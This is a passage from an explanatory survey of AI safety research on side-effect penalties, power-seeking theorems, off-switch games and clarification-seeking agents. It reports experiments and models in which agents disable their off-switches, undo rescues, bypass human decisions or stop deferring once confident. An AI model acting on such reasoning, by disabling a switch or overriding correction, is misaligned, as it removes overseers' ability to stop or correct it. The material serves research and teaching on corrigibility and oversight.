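| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly until the puzzle became too large for it. The neural network could handle the larger puzzle, but it still trapped about one box per episode.

### Choosing a baseline

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state where the dish is intact. An agent that compares the present with the *starting state* therefore takes the dish off the belt, even though this doesn't help with its task. Similarly, a storeroom robot might hide the glass to stop the shopkeeper from selling it.

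An *inaction baseline* compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will smash it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected their reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

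AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which asks at each step what would happen if the agent did nothing now. The agent then pays for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it. Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time to see which side effects returned:

| Method | Traps crate | Hits person | Disables off-switch | Undoes vase rescue | Blocks another's pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
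| AUP | no | no | no | no | no |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
| AUP, penalising losses only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it. Both research groups therefore simulate what happens if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and compare that with doing nothing throughout.

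Even this method can fail. Suppose a robot must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow a vase over unless the robot closes the door behind it. The simulation predicts the breakage, so the robot is penalised for opening the door, but it has to open it anyway. Once outside, the robot gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and no reward for closing it, because the vase will break if the robot does nothing. An inaction baseline that runs from the beginning gives the robot a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed at home.

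Krakovna and colleagues recommended that baseline in 2020 for this reason. However, in predictable worlds their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which led to offsetting with that baseline when it took travel time into account. The 2020 tests didn't include the vase on the belt. Putting back a rescued vase and closing a door both undo the agent's own effects, and a baseline alone isn't enough to determine which of them the designer wants.

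Doing nothing may not be safe either. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling the passenger's coffee doesn't count as a side effect compared with that baseline. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but somebody has to choose a suitable one for each kind of task.

### From dozens of states to billions

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The stated goal doesn't cover green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to learn a separate random reward for each one. The researchers instead trained a neural network on screens from random exploration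 to compress each screen into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal.

| Task | Side effects, relative to ordinary training | Reward, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells, easy | about 75% | similar |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

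These results are encouraging, but they varied. In a further set of runs on the easy creation task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half of the side effects of ordinary training, rather than 28%. The main tests also used the levels the agents had trained on, but AUP still caused fewer side effects than ordinary training when every episode took place in a new level.

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting screen, protected green cells better than AUP agents on two tasks but earned less reward. They usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random, because the screen kept changing whatever they did. AUP penalises reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can move between two states in $k$ steps in either direction, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$.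 With $\gamma = 0.97$ and $k = 2$, that limit is 1.97 out of a possible 33.3.

Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well, or why four or eight did worse. They suspect that the penalty also acted as a shaping reward, which would explain the faster learning they saw on some tasks. The penalty did reduce side effects, but this is weaker evidence for the theory about preserving options than it first appears.

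### Trials with language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's formula to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores $q_i$ from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models. The agent picks the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score and $a_0$ is a safe default action. After each action, $\lambda$ changes by $\eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the harm done, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is the step size. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after doing harm and less cautious otherwise.

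They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with human labels for unethical choices. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 100 steps of one game:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

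In a code-editing test, a similar panel also kept the rate of deliberately harmful edits close to the chosen target, but fewer problems were solved.

The method comes with a guarantee that average harm after $t$ further steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar\lambda$ is a value high enough to make the agent always take the default. The game used $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$. If $\bar\lambda$ were 2, the guarantee after 100 actions with a 5% target would allow 26% violations, more than the agent committed with no oversight. The observed 6.2% is much better than that. The guarantee also requires somebody to observe the harm after each action, and Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

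This experiment uses AUP's formula, but the overseers scored honesty, fairness and harm instead of the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals, which AUP was designed to preserve. The result therefore doesn't show that a language-model agent can avoid harm by preserving that ability.

Other recent work on side effects also specifies the harm directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that can damage the work of an absent team. With a penalty for such damage, the share of favours designed as traps that led to harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking listed rules, such as a rule to read a file before changing it. After training, nearly all episodes on its system-administration and customer-service tasks had no violations,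 and success rates stayed high. This approach works for harms that somebody has listed in advance.

Safeguards for current agents still take reversibility into account. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes a widely used protocol that lets software providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though these labels are only advisory.

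An agent can do serious harm without losing any options. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a model must spend fuel to avoid driving over an animal not mentioned in its instructions. Every model tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. A penalty for lost options would protect the animal only if one of the auxiliary goals depended on that animal.

### Why keeping options open can mean gaining power

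Money, access to buildings and computers, and continued operation are useful for many goals, so an agent that values keeping many goals achievable has a reason to accumulate them. The future-tasks agent without a baseline took a diner's sushi for this reason.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general result. Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and leads to outcomes with certain probabilities. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. Permuting $\theta$ means reassigning its numbers, for example by swapping the rewards of two outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ by $n$ permutations under these conditions:

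- Whenever a version of $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each of the $n$ permutations turns it into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
- The permuted settings are still valid inputs.
- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting versions.

Therefore, among all the permuted versions of any $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof matches each version that favours $A$ with $n$ versions that favour $B$, and the last condition ensures that no version is counted twice.

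Suppose a Pac-Man player can die at once or survive to eat an apple or a cherry. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, death is best in two and survival in four, so $n$ is 2. The decision procedure can be an imperfect maximiser, such as a learning algorithm, as long as changing its reward can redirect it to enough different outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an algorithm that explores well is retargetable to other rooms, but one too weak to leave the first room isn't. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

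"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a policy as power-seeking when it leads to states from which an agent could do well under many different reward functions. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures nearly the same ability with its random auxiliary goals.

The theorem counts settings but doesn't measure how likely each one is. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who don't choose reward functions at random. A designer who wants Pac-Man to die can pick one of the two assignments that favour death. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove people will build agents that seek power over the world. They also list cases where the results don't apply or aren't worrying, such as an agent whose goals match human interests.

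In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that keeps its options open or avoids being switched off may still be very far from disempowering humanity. As an illustration, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does with real tools.

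Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a key or a cash box gives the robot more power depends on what the robot is trying to do. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

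These objections are strong against using the theorem to forecast what trained systems will do. They are weaker for an agent designed to hedge between goals, because it considers many goals and doesn't depend on a designer picking one at random. Thorstad's example still matters, because some candidate goals may oppose taking power. Suppose taking the shop's cash box would add 3 points to what the robot could achieve under each of G1, G2 and G3, but subtract 20 under a fourth candidate goal, "touch nothing but the boxes". A robot that averages over these goals leaves the cash box alone if it gives the fourth a probability above 3/23, about 13%. If the fourth goal is missing from its list, it takes the cash box.

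### Penalising gains as well as losses

AUP penalises the absolute change in what the agent could achieve, so gains count as much as losses. To show why gains should count, Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose designers are about to shut it down. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the off-switch is a gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would ignore that gain, and in their test the version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch.

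Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 with an inaction baseline. Agents using either relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, and left it alone when the penalty covered all changes. The pattern did not hold in another environment, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

The agent must also look far enough ahead. Suppose its one auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step it stays switched on, and $\gamma$ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so comparing the two shows a change of only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down shows a change of 250. A version of AUP without a model of its world couldn't make the longer comparison, and it left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At those settings, it never reached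 its target in the other tasks.

Penalising gains discourages useful improvements. If the shopkeeper asks the robot to build a ramp that will make every later job easier, the robot is penalised for that benefit as if it were a side effect. Turner's no-free-lunch theorem is less of an obstacle here than it was for an agent that must commit to one policy, because an agent can often stay able to pursue both a goal and its reverse until somebody corrects it. This helps only if the person can still make the correction.

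*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-tasks method protect only the agent's own options. If the robot locked the shopkeeper out of her shop, its own ability to move boxes might not change, and the penalty would be close to zero. The paper instead proposes that the agent first rule out actions that would harm the person affected. This requires the agent to know what would harm that person, which it can't learn from random auxiliary goals.

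## When to ask a person and when to defer

The robot can ask the shopkeeper what would upset her, which it can't learn from random auxiliary goals. Asking takes up her time, and she may answer wrongly. Whether the robot should ask depends on how much her answer could change what it does. A similar calculation determines whether the robot should let her stop it.

### What an answer is worth

With equal weights on G1, G2 and G3, a perfect answer would raise the robot's average from 4, the value of Fast, to 19/3, so asking pays if it costs less than 7/3, about 2.33. Almost any other question is worth less. The table compares three yes-or-no questions, each answered correctly:

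| Question | Average value after the answer | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Is it G1? | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| Is it G2? | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Is it G3? | 6.33 | 2.33 |

Each question has a one-in-three chance of a yes, so all three reduce the robot's uncertainty by the same amount, 0.92 bits. The third is worth seven times as much as the first because it separates the goal that makes Fast a disaster from the two that make it the best choice. After a no to the first question, the robot still can't tell whether the goal is G2 or G3, so it has to settle for Careful.

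Now suppose the shopkeeper names her goal correctly only 60% of the time and names each wrong goal 20% of the time. A robot that takes her answer literally chooses Fast if she names G1 or G2 and Leave if she names G3. It averages 4.33, barely more than if it hadn't asked. If the robot instead treats her answer as evidence, then when she names G3, it gives the three goals chances of 20%, 20% and 60%. Careful is then worth 1.8, Leave 1 and Fast 0, so the robot chooses Careful, which raises its overall average to 4.6.

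If she is right only 40% of the time, a robot that obeys her literally averages 3.33, which is worse than not asking. The robot that weighs the evidence picks Fast whatever she says, so asking doesn't help it, and the only downside is the burden of asking.

These figures are for a robot that averages over goals. A robot that uses maximin would give up nothing for even a perfect answer, because it already gets 1 from Leave under every goal and would still get 1 if the answer were G3. A robot that uses minimax regret would give up as much as 5 for the answer, or about 3.2 if it could toss a coin instead. Maximin therefore makes the robot cautious but gives it no reason to find out whether caution is necessary.

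A good fallback also limits the value of a question. If Fast were worth −60 under G3 instead of −6, a perfect answer would be worth 3.33, only one point more than before, because a robot that couldn't ask would switch to Careful.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced in 2016, treats asking as one move in a longer game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R, \theta)$, where $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions and $\theta$ is the person's goal, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities after seeing what the person says and does. Researchers now usually call this setup an *assistance game*.

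The shared reward gives both players a reason to communicate. The shopkeeper might wrap one vase herself to show that it matters, and the robot might wait to see which box she opens first. The robot can also use bound queries in such a game, or ask which states to avoid.

To play well, the robot needs a model of how the person behaves under each goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) explains that once this model is fixed, the game becomes a planning problem for the robot alone. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot must act without seeing part of the state, here the person's goal. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for most real tasks, and the accuracy of the robot's model of the person limits how well it can help.

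### The off-switch game

An agent that is sure of its goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to ask when uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

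- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, for a value of $U$
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- announce the plan and wait, so that she can either let it proceed or switch the robot off

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the plan proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

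A rational person lets the plan proceed exactly when $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses from bad plans. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains from good ones. The incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big\} \ge 0$$

It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

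Suppose the robot in the storeroom plans to carry out Fast, and switching it off leaves the room as it is. Relative to Leave, Fast is worth 9, 7 and −7 under the three goals. Acting at once is worth 3 on average, and waiting to see whether the shopkeeper switches it off is worth 16/3, so the incentive to wait is 7/3. This equals the value of a perfect answer, because the robot learns whether the goal is G3 from whether the shopkeeper switches it off.

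The result depends on the off switch carrying information about the plan's value. If lightning were equally likely to turn the robot off whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off. The result also depends on the robot being able to learn more about its goal. If it can't, it may as well pursue the average of its candidate goals.

A robot that is certain of its plan's value $U$ has nothing to learn from a person. If $\pi$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait for her is $-U(1-\pi)$ when the plan is good and $U\pi$ when it is bad. (The paper prints these two cases in reverse.) If she is perfectly rational, the incentive is zero in both cases, so the robot has no reason to wait for her or bypass her. But if the robot is sure that its plan is worth 9 and expects her to stop it by mistake 5% of the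 time, the incentive is −0.45, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But a robot with a wrong goal can be just as certain of its goal as the car is.

### How quickly the incentive fades

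If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it just as often but at random.

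Suppose the robot expects the plan to be worth 3. The last column of the table shows how often she could make the wrong decision, whatever the value of the plan, before the robot would do better without her:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Incentive to wait for a rational person | Error rate at which the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.0004 | about 1 in 8,000 |

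A robot that is fairly sure of itself therefore has almost no reason to wait, and the slightest doubt about the person outweighs it.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In a simulated version of the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made the robot worse at choosing which plan to propose, and this loss grew with the number of plans.

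### Which human mistakes matter

Assuming a normal distribution is convenient but often unrealistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. They represent an erring person as a rational player whose utility is sometimes reversed, which gives her two possible types. One type always chooses correctly and the other always chooses wrongly, and the robot doesn't know which it faces.

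Only five numbers then matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan is good, $g$ its average gain if it is good, and $l$ its average loss if it is bad. Let $r_g$ be the probability that she allows a good plan and $r_b$ the probability that she stops a bad one. Waiting beats acting at once by

$$(1-p)\,l\,r_b - p\,g\,(1-r_g)$$

(This follows from their proof, but the printed theorem has a misprint.) For the storeroom it is $\tfrac{7}{3}r_b - \tfrac{16}{3}(1-r_g)$.

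A shopkeeper who never stops a good plan is therefore worth waiting for, even if she catches only one bad plan in ten. If she instead catches every bad plan but also stops half the good ones, the robot loses a third of a point on average by waiting for her. Designers who want the robot to keep its switch should thus take particular care to prevent needless interruptions. The robot must also estimate $r_g$ and $r_b$ itself, and if it overrates its own plans, it will count justified interruptions as mistakes.

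*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two robots that can each act or ask for supervision. When the robots aren't sure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them asks for supervision more often as the person becomes less rational. A designer therefore can't assume that results for one robot will hold for two.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

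In the original off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the robot's plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information and finds that a robot playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

For example, suppose the robot can see whether the boxes hold tins or glass, and only the shopkeeper knows whether it is a busy day. All four combinations are equally likely, and Fast is worth the following relative to Leave:

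| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Tins | 9 | 3 |
| Glass | 2 | −7 |

If the robot always waits, she learns nothing about the boxes. She allows the plan on busy days, when it is worth 5.5 on average, and stops it on quiet days, when it would be worth −2, so the overall average is 2.75. If the robot goes ahead when it sees tins and waits when it sees glass, she can infer from its waiting that the boxes hold glass. She then stops the plan only on quiet days, and the average rises to 3.5, the highest possible.

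The robot bypasses her here because nothing she knows could make the plan bad. If it could tell her what was in the boxes, it could wait every time and still average 3.5. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication or information never lowers the expected payoff when both sides play optimally. But a higher payoff doesn't always mean more deference, and they warn that designers may have to trade one for the other. The example's optimal policy is safe only if the robot can reliably tell tins from glass.

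### Learning from choices that people find hard to make

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns what the person wants. The person first signals her preferences by choosing between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then tries a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets her decide.

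Their main results agree with those of the original game. Deferring is always optimal when the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal when her choices are noisy and the robot is certain. If each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational person. They conclude that a person who values the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for asking.

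The model also covers a person who can't tell two options apart when their values are close. Suppose the new recipe is worth 5 and the old one 4, but she can't detect a difference smaller than 2. If the robot defers, she picks neither over the other, and the model scores the result as the pair of values 5 and 4, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. A robot that already knows the values gets 5 by going ahead with the new recipe, so deferring is worse. If she has several utilities that conflict, such as taste and health, some options can't be ranked. For an uncertain robot, no other action then beats deferring to a rational person on every utility, but the theory may not determine which action the robot should take.

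In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes did, and their decisions were similar. Failing to defer is different in practice from disabling the off switch, since a robot can clear a room without asking and still stop when somebody tells it to. Benavoli and colleagues treat the two as the same. They also assume that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which they consider unlikely in real applications.

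### When the intended goal is missing

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey re-examines how far agents in assistance games accept correction when their model is wrong. The robot still receives a reward function with an unknown parameter, but there may be no value of the parameter that makes the function match the person's. The robot's starting beliefs about the parameter may then be wrong too.

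Suppose the storeroom robot considers only G1 and G2, but the shopkeeper wants G3. Fast is worth 9 or 7 more than Leave under the goals the robot considers, so it can only interpret an order to stop as a mistake. It expects to gain nothing by waiting for her if she is rational, and to lose value if she might err. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass her when she most needs to stop it.

Asking more questions may not help an agent that is unsure only about the details of a wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it could keep asking people about colours without ever considering that they don't want the paperclips.

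### An agent with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that the problem goes beyond bad starting beliefs. The hope behind the off-switch game is that a robot will let people stop it because they know more about its goal than it does. But in his view, the robot would do even better to learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

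In the storeroom example, suppose the robot assigns probability $q$ to G3 and splits the rest equally between G1 and G2. If the shopkeeper makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, the robot should wait for her only if that rate is below $7q/(8-q)$. When $q$ is one third, the robot should wait even if she is wrong up to about 30% of the time. If she is wrong 1% of the time, it should stop waiting for her once $q$ falls below about 1.1%.

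In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

One reply is that this is harmless if the robot has learned the right goal, since a robot that correctly believes the shopkeeper wants G1 would serve her better by ignoring a mistaken order to stop. On this view, the danger is that the robot learns the wrong goal, and Yudkowsky's argument raises no problem beyond getting the candidate goals and the model of the person right. But people want an off switch largely because they may fail to solve that problem, so a switch that works only when they have succeeded gives them little protection.

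Another reply is that a robot may never be certain of a person's goal. A person's behaviour often fits several goals, and the trials on lawns and paths left Alice's robot as unsure about lava as before. A new situation can therefore give even an experienced robot a reason to ask again. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it holds only if the intended goal is still among the candidates and a person's answer could help identify it.

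Some defenders of the uncertainty approach accept the conclusion and say that nobody should expect a rational agent to defer forever on matters it has settled. Lasting deference would then need another basis. Wängberg and colleagues list three alternatives: making the agent indifferent to being switched off, preventing it from learning that it could be switched off, and making it prefer to be off. Each has problems. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier work on indifference could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

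Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that uncertainty can't be relied on to guarantee control permanently. It is a much weaker objection to using uncertainty to decide which questions to ask while the robot still has a lot to learn.

### Language models that weigh the value of a question

Users often give language models ambiguous requests. Someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a method called REVOIR that applies the value-of-information calculation to such requests. At each turn, a language model does the following:

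1. It lists what the user might mean, usually as five hypotheses in plain words, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it under each hypothesis.
3. It drafts several questions, simulates the user's reply to each under every hypothesis, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, less the cost of asking, is better than that of answering now.

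If the user can correct a wrong answer, the method counts the correction as information too, which can make it better to answer first.

The researchers tested REVOIR on a set of ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. One rival, ReAct, simply lets the model reason before each step and decide for itself whether to ask. Another samples 20 ReAct responses, takes a majority vote on whether to ask, and picks the best response on the winning side. A third uses REVOIR's procedure but values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the tightest limits on message length for the two methods that use such limits:

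| Method | Score, first answer final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.80 | 0.568 | 4.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAct, 20 samples | 0.564 | 5.63 | 0.552 | 6.45 | 0.73 |
| Reduction in uncertainty | 0.526 | 1.96 | 0.560 | 2.24 | 1.39 |
| REVOIR | 0.537 | 1.94 | 0.564 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

REVOIR's scores are close to ReAct's, so its main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. It was also the only method that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. With looser limits and final answers, it scored 0.553 but asked 5.57 questions.

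The advantage was larger on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users it had seen and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it roughly matched that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

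Giving a model more time to think didn't make it ask more questions. GPT-5.4-mini, using ReAct, asked very few at any reasoning setting above low, and the researchers suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer instead. They saw a similar trend in other reasoning models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several interpretations in one long answer instead of asking or picking one. These are all small models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. The simulated users were fairly realistic, since people agreed with them about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases.

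### Two methods from June 2026

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler method that changes only the prompt. At each step, the model reports its confidence in its next action and a score for how incomplete the user's request seems. If the incompleteness score is at least 0.5, the model must ask for clarification. The two scores are meant to distinguish hard tasks from vague ones, since a single confidence score is low for both.

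Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in an online shop and a simulated household. "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked, it received the full instruction. The baselines used a single confidence score, with or without keeping past scores in the agent's memory. The table shows results averaged over five models. F1 combines the share of vague tasks on which an agent asked with the share of its clarifying questions that came on vague tasks.

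| Method | Shop, F1 | Shop, tasks completed | Household, F1 | Household, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 10.0% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 7.9% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 10.3% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

The new method has the highest F1 in both settings, but an agent that asked a question on every task would score 0.67, because half the tasks are vague. In the shop, the average model scored much lower. In the household, the models were better at telling vague tasks from clear ones, but they completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked on 93% of the vague household tasks, yet its completion rate was 23%, compared with 54% for the baseline with one confidence score. Matsnev suggests that the models spent too much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete. The study records whether an agent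 asked, but not how many questions it needed.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small separate model to ask the questions. During training, the model received a reward when the user's reply made the true goal more probable, by the model's own estimate. Useless questions brought zero or negative reward, so the model also learned when not to ask. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so the model could not gain rewards by asking vague ones.

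The tests used 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with five language models as the main agent. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained questioner, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained questioner asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0%. In a separate test, success rose as the researchers allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary questions distract the agent.

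With Qwen3-8B as the main agent, even complete instructions didn't help much. The success rate was 15.4% with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when the agent had the user's full intent from the start. Vague requests therefore didn't cause most of that agent's failures.

### Vague wording and high stakes

Matsnev's agents ask when the wording is incomplete, whatever the consequences. They ask a question when told "Put a mug somewhere", even if any shelf would do, but may not when told "Delete everything in this folder", even if the folder holds the only copy of the shop's accounts. Deng and colleagues reward the questioner for learning about the goal, regardless of how much damage a wrong guess would do. Their questioner also speaks only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, which is too late if the tool has cancelled a flight.

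REVOIR comes closest to asking when the stakes warrant it, because it compares the results of acting with and without an answer. Its formula can include how bad a wrong action would be, and the method asked about half as many questions when users could correct its mistakes. But the question-answering experiments penalized only long messages, the kitchen experiments subtracted a tiny fixed amount per question, and a mistake could not score below zero in either. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method would ask more often when a mistake could do serious harm.

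A better test would change only the damage and keep the wording and the agent's doubts the same. Suppose the storeroom robot gives G3 a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between G1 and G2. If Fast is worth −6 under G3, a perfect answer is worth 0.07, and the robot should usually act without asking. If Fast is worth −6,000 under G3, the same answer is worth about 4.5. A score for vague wording or a measure of information gain would be the same in both cases, so an agent that relied on either would ask equally often.
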